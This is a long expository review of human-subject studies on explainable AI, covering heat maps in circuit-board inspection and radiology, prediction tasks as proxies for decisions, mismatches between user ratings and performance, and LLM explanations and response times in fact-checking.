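On average, the radiologists missed fewer than one of the seven lesions, while the AI missed two. However, the radiologists raised about ten false alarms and the AI only three, so the AI had higher plain accuracy. A hospital that would accept seven more unnecessary follow-up scans to find one or two more lesions should prefer the radiologists. This study also had no unaided group, so complementary performance is again unproven.

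### The same boards with non-experts

Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited on Mechanical Turk and added a group with no AI. Of the 861 people who started, 430 remained after the researchers excluded those who dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or performed implausibly badly.

| | No AI | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
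| Participants | 142 | 151 | 137 | – |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
| Defect detection rate | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 92.9% |

Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.7) and the detection rate by 11.3 points (4.8 to 17.7), about as much as for the factory workers. Mean time per board did not differ significantly (4.61 seconds without heat maps and 4.50 with them). The margin of error is about 0.4 seconds, so this is better evidence than the factory timings that heat maps don't slow people down much.

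The non-experts did better with the AI than without it, but as a group they stayed well below the AI alone. With heat maps, they overruled 79.1% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 65.8% without them (P < 0.001). Explanations can therefore improve both people's performance and their judgement of the AI's advice, and still leave the human-AI pair worse than the AI alone.

### Checking an answer with a heat map

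Fok and Weld (2023) offer a possible reason why heat maps helped here when highlighted words did not help people judge reviews. In *In Search of Verifiability*, they argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check whether the AI's answer is correct, so explaining how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

The main example is a maze that the AI classifies as solvable. The person has to decide whether this is correct. Without an explanation, they must solve the maze, trust the AI or ignore it. If the AI draws its path, they can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. They can then accept the good answers and focus on the bad ones. As a result, the pair can perform better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

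The check works in only one direction. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's solution is wrong, but another path may still exist. Highlighted words in a film review are even less useful for checking the AI's answer. The AI may have called a review positive because of the words "special effects wowed me", but those words don't show whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

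Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. All five results with checkable explanations showed complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not show it, and in the remaining three people did as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already known. The five successes also all came from mazes or question-answering tasks, so something else about those tasks might explain the successes.

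They list medical applications among the tasks where explanations usually don't allow checking, and none of the image-classification explanations in their table allowed it. The factory result may still fit their theory, which is about whether a particular explanation makes a particular answer easier to check. If a heat map marks one corner of a circuit board, the worker can compare that corner with the reference picture and see that a component is missing, or that the AI has reacted to a harmless speck of dust. This takes little expertise, which would explain why the non-experts gained about as much as the factory workers.

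A chest X-ray is harder to check than a board. A heat map may direct a radiologist to a pale patch, but the radiologist still has to judge whether it is a lesion, and healthy lungs vary too much to be compared against a single reference picture. The theory predicts that heat maps should help less with catching the AI's mistakes on X-rays than on boards, and on average they did.

Part of the factory result fits the theory less well. The reported averages imply that each worker with heat maps made ten or eleven more correct decisions than a worker without them. About three of these were defects the worker would otherwise have missed. The other seven or eight were good boards the worker would otherwise have rejected, and the AI had correctly passed nearly all of them. Heat maps are least useful as proof for good boards. A red patch leads the worker to a possible defect, but a blue board shows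 only that the AI found nothing, and the worker would have to inspect the whole board to confirm it. Perhaps workers checked the few brightest spots, found nothing wrong and passed the board, which would be a partial check. Or perhaps the blue reassured them, and their decisions were correct only because the AI was so accurate.

The experiments can't separate these possibilities. Random assignment supports the claim that heat maps caused the improvement, but Senoner and colleagues didn't record where people looked or ask them to point to the defect. They write that the heat map carries no more information "from an AI perspective", because the score is the same. But it also gives the person a location, which the score doesn't. A plain arrow pointing at the same spot might have worked just as well, without explaining anything about the AI.

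To test whether people benefit from heat maps by using them to check the AI's answers, researchers could show some participants heat maps that mark the wrong place while keeping the scores unchanged. The improvement should then disappear, whereas much of it should remain if heat maps only make the AI look more trustworthy. An easier first step would be to split the existing data by the AI's answer and by whether the heat map covered the real defect, but with only two missed defects and three false alarms, there would be few cases to compare.

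### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Studies with clinicians don't generally reproduce the positive result. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies with at least 30 clinicians. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six no effect and two a loss. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that 76 of 87 studies comparing people with and without AI reported positive results, but these results include the benefit of the AI's answer.

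*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports the highest recent accuracy figures. With heat maps, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy and read about 25% faster. But the study design is weak. The radiologists always read the same scans without heat maps first, so practice may explain the gains.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands, using an AI that was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw a heat map, could change their diagnosis, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The feedback improved accuracy overall, but not when the AI was wrong or when students read X-rays that showed an abnormality. No group saw the AI's diagnosis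 without the heat map.

*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) had people check whether a computer had correctly aligned a two-dimensional image with a three-dimensional one. Participants worked without AI, with an AI, and with an AI that came with explanations. They often did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. They still rated the AI as more helpful and trustworthy when it came with explanations.

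If heat maps help by showing people where to check, they have to mark the right place. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist with over ten years' experience scored explanations for 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). With every technique, including Grad-CAM, most explanations scored 0, and the image-based techniques often highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. These scores are one person's opinion of one set of models, but a reader who checks the area marked by a misplaced heat map will not find the lesion there. A reader who sees an obviously misplaced heat map might still realize that something is wrong with the AI. But Fok and Weld point out that an AI can be right for the wrong reason, so rejecting its answer because of the heat map may be a mistake.

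*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports more directly on checking. Radiologists in the study used several types of explanation to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type let them find local errors by verifying individual lesions, but did not help them judge the reasoning behind the overall stage.

A simpler marker than a heat map may also be enough. Participants in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) found bounding boxes, which are rectangles around the suspicious area, easier to understand than heat maps (average ratings of 3.67 and 2.73). Many also thought heat maps would not speed up diagnosis. These are opinions, and the radiologists whom Senoner and colleagues timed were no slower with heat maps. Boxes would still be a useful comparison in a performance study because they show the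 location and little else.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) criticises papers that present heat maps as marking "the right region" without testing whether the highlighted pixels drive the AI's prediction. Fok and Weld consider what drives the prediction less important for a single decision than whether the person can check the answer. A worker who finds a missing component under a red patch can reject the board whatever caused the AI's low score. But an engineer deciding whether to use the same AI on a new product needs to know what caused the score, and a higher detection rate in a user study doesn't show that.

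## Predicting the AI's answer compared with doing the task

Researchers can test whether people understand what drives an AI's answers by asking them to predict those answers. In *forward simulation*, a participant sees a new case, often with an explanation, and predicts the AI's answer. In *counterfactual simulation*, the participant sees a case with the AI's answer and predicts what the AI would answer if some details changed. Both tests count a prediction as correct when it matches the AI's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

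Prediction is a *proxy task* when researchers use it to stand in for the decisions people will later make with the AI. They assume that someone with a good mental model of the AI can predict its answers and should also know when to follow them. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by running a prediction experiment and a decision experiment with the same explainable system.

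### The same AI in two experiments

Participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food. For each one, the AI had to decide whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers scripted its answers and made it right 75% of the time. It gave two kinds of explanation:

- An *inductive* explanation showed four other plates that the AI considered similar, and left the person to work out what they implied.
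- A *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

Either kind of explanation could reveal a mistake by the AI. For a plate of apples and beets, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar plates showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content along with the explanation and answered "What will the AI decide?" In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations saw one kind for half the pictures and the other kind for the rest.

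| | Predicting, inductive | Predicting, deductive | Deciding, inductive | Deciding, deductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 64% | 64% | 74% (calculated) | 73% (calculated) |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answer trusted and preferred it more with inductive explanations, while people who made the decisions did so with deductive ones. A designer who ran only the prediction experiment would have picked the explanations that most users liked less when doing the real task.

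Ratings from the decision experiment would also have misled the designer, because people trusted the inductive explanations less but caught more of the AI's mistakes with them. When the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones (p = 0.01). Overall accuracy hardly differed, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the pictures and people did slightly better with deductive explanations on the rest.

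Ratings and performance did both rise when the AI gave explanations. People got 46% right without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with explanations, and their trust in the AI was 3.56 with explanations against 3.17 without. But the 6-point gain from explanations is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test's degrees of freedom show that the researchers treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, although answers from the same person tend to be alike. They do report repeating both experiments and getting the same main results.

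Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversed preferences to mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer had to study the explanations, and they rated the deductive ones as more demanding. People who made the decisions could skip an explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect many did so when they saw a list of ingredients.

A third study fits this account. Eleven people thought aloud while doing the decision task, and eight of them preferred inductive explanations, as people in the prediction experiment had. Talking about the explanations may have forced them to pay attention to them. But most of these participants were graduate students, whereas the online experiments recruited from Mechanical Turk, so the difference could also come from who took part.

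The two online experiments also differed in what participants knew. People who predicted the AI's answer already knew the true fat content, so they had no use for nutritional information. People who made the decisions had to estimate the fat content, and a list of ingredients might have seemed more helpful to them. This difference could have reversed preferences even if everyone had studied the explanations equally closely.

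### What a prediction score contains

Participants in the prediction experiment could have scored 75% by always giving the true answer, because the AI was right 75% of the time. On average they scored 64%. When the AI was wrong, predicting its answer required some insight into how it worked, and participants did worse than the 50% they would have got by guessing. The overall score was therefore a poor measure of how well they understood the AI.

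This weakens the case against prediction tasks in general. The experiment shows that one prediction task failed to detect a 15-point difference in how well people caught mistakes, and a better-designed task might have detected it.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to predict an AI's answers. They used as many cases the AI got wrong as cases it got right, so people who always gave the true answer would score 50%. In their forward test, they explained one set of cases and tested people on another, because many explanations give away the AI's answer. Participants made predictions before and after seeing explanations.

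Thirty-two students took these tests on film reviews and income data, with five types of explanation. LIME, which supplied the highlighted words in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, improved predictions by 11 points on the income data (p = 0.014). A method that showed a similar past case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one. The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the other methods may have had benefits that the study was too small to detect.

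### Predicting a mistake without recognising it

Even a perfect prediction score doesn't show that a user knows when to overrule the AI. For example, an AI might label every salad low in fat, and a user might believe the same thing. If they look at 20 plates, including five salads covered in oily dressing, the user could predict all 20 of the AI's answers correctly. If the AI is right about the other 15 plates and the user accepts its advice, the two together get 15 of the 20 right, the same as the AI alone. To catch the five mistakes, the user needs to know that oily dressing adds fat, which practice at predicting the AI wouldn't teach them.

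Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found a similar gap in experiments on New York apartment prices. Participants had help from a statistical model that used either two or eight features. Some saw how the model calculated its estimate, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only the result. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants with a model predicted its estimate for each apartment, saw the actual estimate, and then estimated the price themselves.

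People who could see how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its answers, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers invented the last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so that the model would overprice it. The two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's estimate. People who could see the model's workings corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 people had the same result.

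People who saw the workings of either model were worse at correcting the wrong price, even though those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were the worst at predicting that model. These results therefore don't show that learning to predict a model makes people worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In their third experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who were warned that the combination was unusual. The warning drew their attention to the apartment, which they needed to look at to see that the price was wrong, without telling them more about how the model worked.

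### Ratings that disagree with performance

The mismatch between ratings and performance also occurs with material other than pictures of food. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation. Each of 286 participants saw one kind while answering 14 multiple-choice questions about short everyday scenarios. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong.

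The study's three objective measures were accuracy, completion time, and reliance (how often people agreed with the assistant). None differed significantly between the eight groups.

Ratings did differ on a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were, with possible totals from 30 to 210. Counterfactual explanations, which described how the scenario would have to change for another answer to be right, averaged 177, significantly more than the 158 for no explanation. A table of probabilities averaged 145, significantly less than every other kind of explanation. The ratings therefore favor counterfactuals over probability tables, but the accuracy results give no reason to prefer either. With about 36 people per group, though, the study could have missed moderate differences in accuracy.

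Across individuals, ratings and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.15), so ratings account for about 2% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation doesn't establish that explainability "significantly improves performance", as Silva and colleagues suggest. Participants saw the right answer and their running score after every question and rated the explanations at the end, so those who had done well may have rated the explanations more generously. The comparison between randomly assigned groups could show an improvement, and it found none.

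Conversely, performance can differ when ratings don't. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 people to choose the best age to start claiming US Social Security payments. After each practice question, one group got explanations with useful information, another got *placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but contain nothing new, and a third got none. All three groups then took a test without help.

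People who had received useful explanations made smaller errors on the test than those who had received placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were equally satisfied. The group with useful explanations also earned significantly more bonus money than people with no explanations (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073). The test measured what people had learned about the task, so it doesn't show how well they would decide with an AI's advice on the screen. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports better scores with useful explanations and no significant differences in survey ratings.

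People's ratings of explanations don't reliably match their prediction scores either. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the AI better after explanations they had rated highly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on a seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Adding a satisfaction survey therefore can't fix the shortcomings of a prediction task used in place of a performance test.

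### When prediction is a good test

Prediction tasks are popular partly because they are cheap. Buçinca and colleagues concede that experiments with realistic tasks take a lot of time and money and could slow the field down. In their own experiments, participants earned $2 for a 7-minute prediction session and $5 for a 10-minute decision session. The saving is much larger when only the real task needs radiologists.

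Some researchers replace participants with simulated users. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used them to find out which explanations suit which tasks, then checked the results on people. Seven of 17 effects held up, and none were reversed. Simulated users are therefore good enough for choosing which explanations to test on people, but they can't replace the test.

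Prediction can also isolate understanding in a way that decisions can't. A person may make a good decision because they know the subject, and the explanation had nothing to do with it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, removed this possibility by having 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify abstract curves. Heat maps marked the part of each curve that determined the AI's answer, and the researchers shifted them off target by a known amount:

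| Overlap between the heat map and the part that mattered | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so heat maps that were 30% off target were nearly useless. If the study had used bird pictures or X-rays, people could have made up for a bad heat map by looking at the picture, and the effect would have been harder to see. Much of the effect would also have been missed if people had only assessed their own understanding. Of the people with the worst heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the best.

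Baer and colleagues call prediction a "minimal requirement", arguing that explanations that don't help people predict an AI under controlled conditions are unlikely to improve their decisions. Fok and Weld's maze example is a reason to doubt this, because a person who sees the AI's path run through a wall can reject it without being able to predict the AI's path through the next maze. Failing a prediction test therefore counts against an explanation meant to teach people how the AI works, but much less against one meant to help them check an answer.

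Predicting what the system will do is part of debugging and auditing. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design apartments that their model would overprice because they could read its formula and see how much it added for each bathroom. Engineers look for faults in the same way. An auditor who asks whether a lender's AI would have approved the same applicant at a different age is doing counterfactual simulation, so a test of counterfactual simulation directly measures the auditor's work.

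An auditor also has to report the reason for the AI's behaviour, and a prediction score can overstate how well someone knows it. When shown fully accurate heat maps, 23 of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of them could name the pattern it used. Nine named the wrong pattern and two named none. Some may have understood the pattern but struggled to put it into words. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of a tool for assessing whether an AI is fair, therefore combines prediction questions with factual questions and requests for explanations in the user's own words. It warns that multiple-choice questions can overestimate understanding, because people can guess an answer or recognise one they couldn't have produced themselves.

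## Correctness and response time in fact-checking

An explanation that doesn't make people more accurate can still be useful if it makes them faster. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared ChatGPT's explanations with Wikipedia passages as aids to fact-checking. People were about equally accurate with either, but they took less than half as long with the explanations. The advantage of explanations is less clear when the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right.

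### ChatGPT's explanations and Wikipedia passages

The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that people wrote from Wikipedia articles in order to fool other people. One was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons (true). Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, without searching the internet. They worked in one of five conditions, with 16 people in each:

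- the claim alone;
- the claim with the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia;
- the claim with a short ChatGPT explanation, which included its verdict;
- the claim with two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that it was true and the other that it was false;
- the claim with both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

The researchers put the same ten paragraphs in the prompt of a 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, compared with 59.5% without the paragraphs.

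| | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | 69% (calculated) | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 77% (calculated) | 87% | 43% |

People took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages, 1.0 with an explanation and 2.7 with both. Explanations clearly saved time compared with passages, by 1.5 minutes per claim with a margin of error of about 0.6. Equal accuracy is much less certain. The two aids differed by one point, but with 16 people per group the margin of error on that difference is almost 8 points, so either aid could lead to clearly better accuracy than the other.

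When ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people who read its explanation were less accurate than people who had no help (35% against 49%). Each participant saw only four or five such claims, so these figures are rough. Participants often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted the explanation.

Participants who caught a mistake most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself (40.7% of these cases). For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York.

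Compared with a single explanation, two opposing explanations helped people catch significantly more of ChatGPT's mistakes, but made them significantly less accurate when its single verdict would have been right. ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim by inventing a supporting fact, and readers had no way to look it up. By the formula for combined accuracy, people would be equally accurate with either format only if ChatGPT were right 60% of the time.

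Adding the explanation to the passages saved no time. It also made no significant difference to accuracy, whether ChatGPT was right or wrong. Most people who saw both based their judgement on the passages.

No participant saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the explanation's effect on accuracy or response time. Copying every verdict would have given 78% accuracy, which is higher than participants achieved with the explanations.

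### Adding the answer without an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, included the condition that Si and colleagues left out. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question, giving either the answer alone or the answer with a paragraph of supporting reasons, three links to sources, or both. Each participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

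The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Perplexity, an AI search engine. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) | Minutes, AI right | Minutes, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
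| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Without sources, explanations raised correctness by 11.0 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The net gain of 3.2 points depends on the researchers' choice to make the AI right half the time. In this experiment, sources alone were better overall than explanations alone. But if people responded to a better AI's right and wrong answers as they did here, explanations alone would do better once the AI was right about 75% of the time.

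Sources improved participants' accuracy both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 37.0% among participants who clicked and 24.2% among those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. The sources also tended to be accurate and relevant, which isn't true of every link an AI supplies.

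Kim and colleagues also found that contradictions helped people spot mistakes. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People were right 30.3% of the time with these explanations and 16.7% with the consistent ones (p = 0.002). The researchers didn't assign contradictions at random, so those three questions might have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result agrees with what participants told Si and colleagues.

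In newer experiments, explanations don't always make people accept more mistakes. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the evidence to identify explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who reported relying more on the AI used explanations more, while those who reported relying less used the evidence more.

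On law-exam questions, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports 72.5% accuracy for people with a language model's explanations, 48.5% for people with only its prediction, and 60% for the model alone. Copying the model would have given people only 60%, so to reach 72.5% they had to correct some of its mistakes. They may have managed this because a law-exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can test the AI's argument against the text, whereas checking a claim about Neptune's moons requires a fact from another source. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer.

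Participants in the studies by Si and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues saw fixed responses and couldn't question the AI further. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let participants ask a live chatbot unlimited questions. Its results differed from those of a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which chatbot responses did not significantly help people judge headlines. The format is one suspected reason, but the newer chatbot could also search the web, and the headlines were more recent. In both of these chatbot studies, wrong verdicts significantly influenced what people believed.

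### What a response time can mean

Response time is how long a person takes to answer after being shown a case. A short response time may mean that the explanation made the answer easier to check, or that the person didn't check it. Si and colleagues suspect that people didn't check, because they spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since someone could examine every explanation with equal care and still miss an invented fact.

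In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, response times are better evidence that people checked the AI's answers. When there was no explanation, adding sources lengthened response times by about 11 seconds if the AI was right and 30 seconds if it was wrong. The difference was significant, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with the sources. People apparently slowed down when they found a conflict.

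A long response time may only mean that there was more to read. The ten Wikipedia paragraphs averaged 188 words each, so reading them all at 240 words a minute would take nearly eight minutes. People took 2.5 minutes, so they must have skipped most of the text. The interface encouraged this by showing only the first paragraph in full until they clicked to expand the others. Explanations therefore saved time partly by reducing the search for a relevant sentence.

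Reading time can also hide a reduction in thinking time. The explanation of the right answer about Brazil is about 80 words long and takes 20 seconds to read. Yet when the AI was right, adding an explanation increased the average response time by only two seconds. People may have skimmed the explanation, or read it and thought less about the question. Or they may have typed less, since response time was measured until the participant clicked "next" and may have included writing an optional follow-up question. Participants wanted to ask one 71% of the time after a right answer alone and 28% after a right answer with an explanation.

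People can also be slow because they are confused. Among the 16 people who had only ChatGPT's explanations, those who took longer tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.54). This correlation is stronger than "weak", as Si and colleagues describe it, but it is very uncertain with only 16 people, and it was the only sizeable one of the five they calculated. If the correlation is real, it may be because these people had nothing to check the explanation against, so they could easily have spent the extra time talking themselves out of a right answer. When they rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was personal knowledge or a guess (46.4%).

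Careful checking doesn't guarantee a better answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays of an AI's uncertainty on difficult medical questions and found no significant differences in accuracy or completion time. One participant described carefully verifying information through web searches and being very confident in the final answers, but half of those answers were wrong.

Mueller and colleagues warn that response times are meaningless without context, because tasks differ so much in how long they take. Ten seconds is slow for rejecting a song recommendation and fast for checking a claim about planetary science. To tell whether a person was thinking or reading, researchers also need a record of what the person did, such as which links they opened.

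### Analysing response times

Response times are usually skewed because they can't fall below zero, but an interruption can make them much longer. In the answer-only condition of Kim and colleagues' study, people took an average of 1.05 minutes when the AI was right, with a standard deviation of 1.23 minutes. A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that a few responses took much longer than the rest.

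Suppose someone checks nine claims in 50 seconds each and takes 600 seconds over a tenth. The mean is 105 seconds, which isn't close to any of the ten times. The median is 50 seconds and is unaffected by how long the slow claim took. Averaging the logarithms of the times and converting the result back to seconds gives 64 seconds. Logarithms reduce the influence of very long times without discarding them. They also turn differences into ratios, so a result is reported as "people took 20% longer" instead of "people took 12 seconds longer".

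The mean is sometimes a better choice than the median. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people clicked on a source about a quarter of the time when they could. They took 2.11 minutes when they clicked and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. The median would mostly reflect the people who didn't click, and could miss the extra minute of checking that made sources useful. An employer who wants to know how many hours 1,000 claims will take also needs the mean, because the total includes the slow claims.

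Researchers often remove extreme times. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) excluded people who answered at least three questions in under three seconds each, or who took much longer on one question than on the rest. These rules remove people who weren't doing the task. But people who accept the AI's answer without reading it also respond very quickly, so a strict limit can remove some of the over-reliance that a study is trying to measure. Researchers should set the limit before seeing the data and report the results with and without the excluded people.

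Mueller and colleagues mention that researchers can report times separately for correct and incorrect judgements. This can show whether people were slow because they were struggling, but it can mislead when used to compare conditions, because an explanation changes which claims people get right. If it helps them correctly judge hard claims that take a long time, the average time for correct answers will rise even if no one takes longer on any claim. Splitting the times by whether the AI was right avoids this problem because the AI's answer is fixed before the person responds.

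### How costly an error has to be

Suppose people check claims with 75% accuracy at 60 seconds each using one tool, and with 80% accuracy at 120 seconds each using another. In an hour, they produce:

| | Claims checked | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster tool | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Slower tool | 30 | 24 | 6 |

The faster tool gives nearly twice as many correct answers, but also more than twice as many errors. To choose between them for a fixed pile of claims, convert errors into time. If each error costs $C$ seconds to put right, then a claim costs $60 + 0.25C$ seconds on average with the faster tool and $120 + 0.20C$ with the slower one. The slower tool is better when

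$$C > \frac{120 - 60}{0.80 - 0.75} = 1{,}200 \text{ seconds}$$

An error that takes five minutes to correct doesn't justify the slower tool. One that takes a day to correct does.

If instead the hours are fixed and there are always more claims to check, the faster tool adds 21 correct answers and 9 errors per hour. It is better unless an error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Reporting only correct answers per hour implicitly treats errors as harmless.

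In Si and colleagues' study, people were faster on average with explanations than with passages and about as accurate, so there was no trade-off between correctness and response time. This result depends on ChatGPT having been right 78% of the time. If it had been right only 60% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have been 66% accurate with explanations and 69% with passages. Passages would take about 91 seconds longer per claim, so they would be worth using if avoiding an error were worth more than about 54 minutes.

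Some aids save time without this risk. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had people check AI-generated answers using a full document, passages a search tool selected from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the answer was supported. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. The explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and lost accuracy, especially when answers were long.

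### Explanations under time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues tested the effects of time pressure. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70. Each recommendation came with an explanation, an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine and that people could easily check.

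In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others saw a countdown for the whole session and another that recommended 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer. People with the AI saw its advice either immediately or after giving their own answer. Over-reliance here is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

| | No timer: score | Seconds | Over-reliance | Timer: score | Seconds | Over-reliance |
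|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When the AI's advice came first, people worked almost twice as fast under time pressure and scored only 0.03 lower. They also followed 59% of the AI's bad recommendations, up from 41% (p = 0.008). They had partly stopped checking, but their scores and times alone would have made them look more efficient. Because every recommendation came with an explanation, the experiment can't show whether explanations reduced or increased this effect.

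Under time pressure, asking people to answer first took 14 seconds longer per alien and raised the score by 0.02. Dividing the extra time by the gain suggests that the time is worthwhile if a point is worth more than 700 seconds. But the margin of error on the score runs from a loss of about 0.02 to a gain of about 0.06. With a gain of 0.06, the threshold falls to under 240 seconds, and with no gain or a loss, the extra time is never worthwhile. This kind of threshold should be reported with a range as well as a single figure, particularly when the difference in accuracy is small.

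In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After a block with the timer, people kept working quickly without it. This made the two conditions harder to compare, so the researchers then gave each person only one condition.

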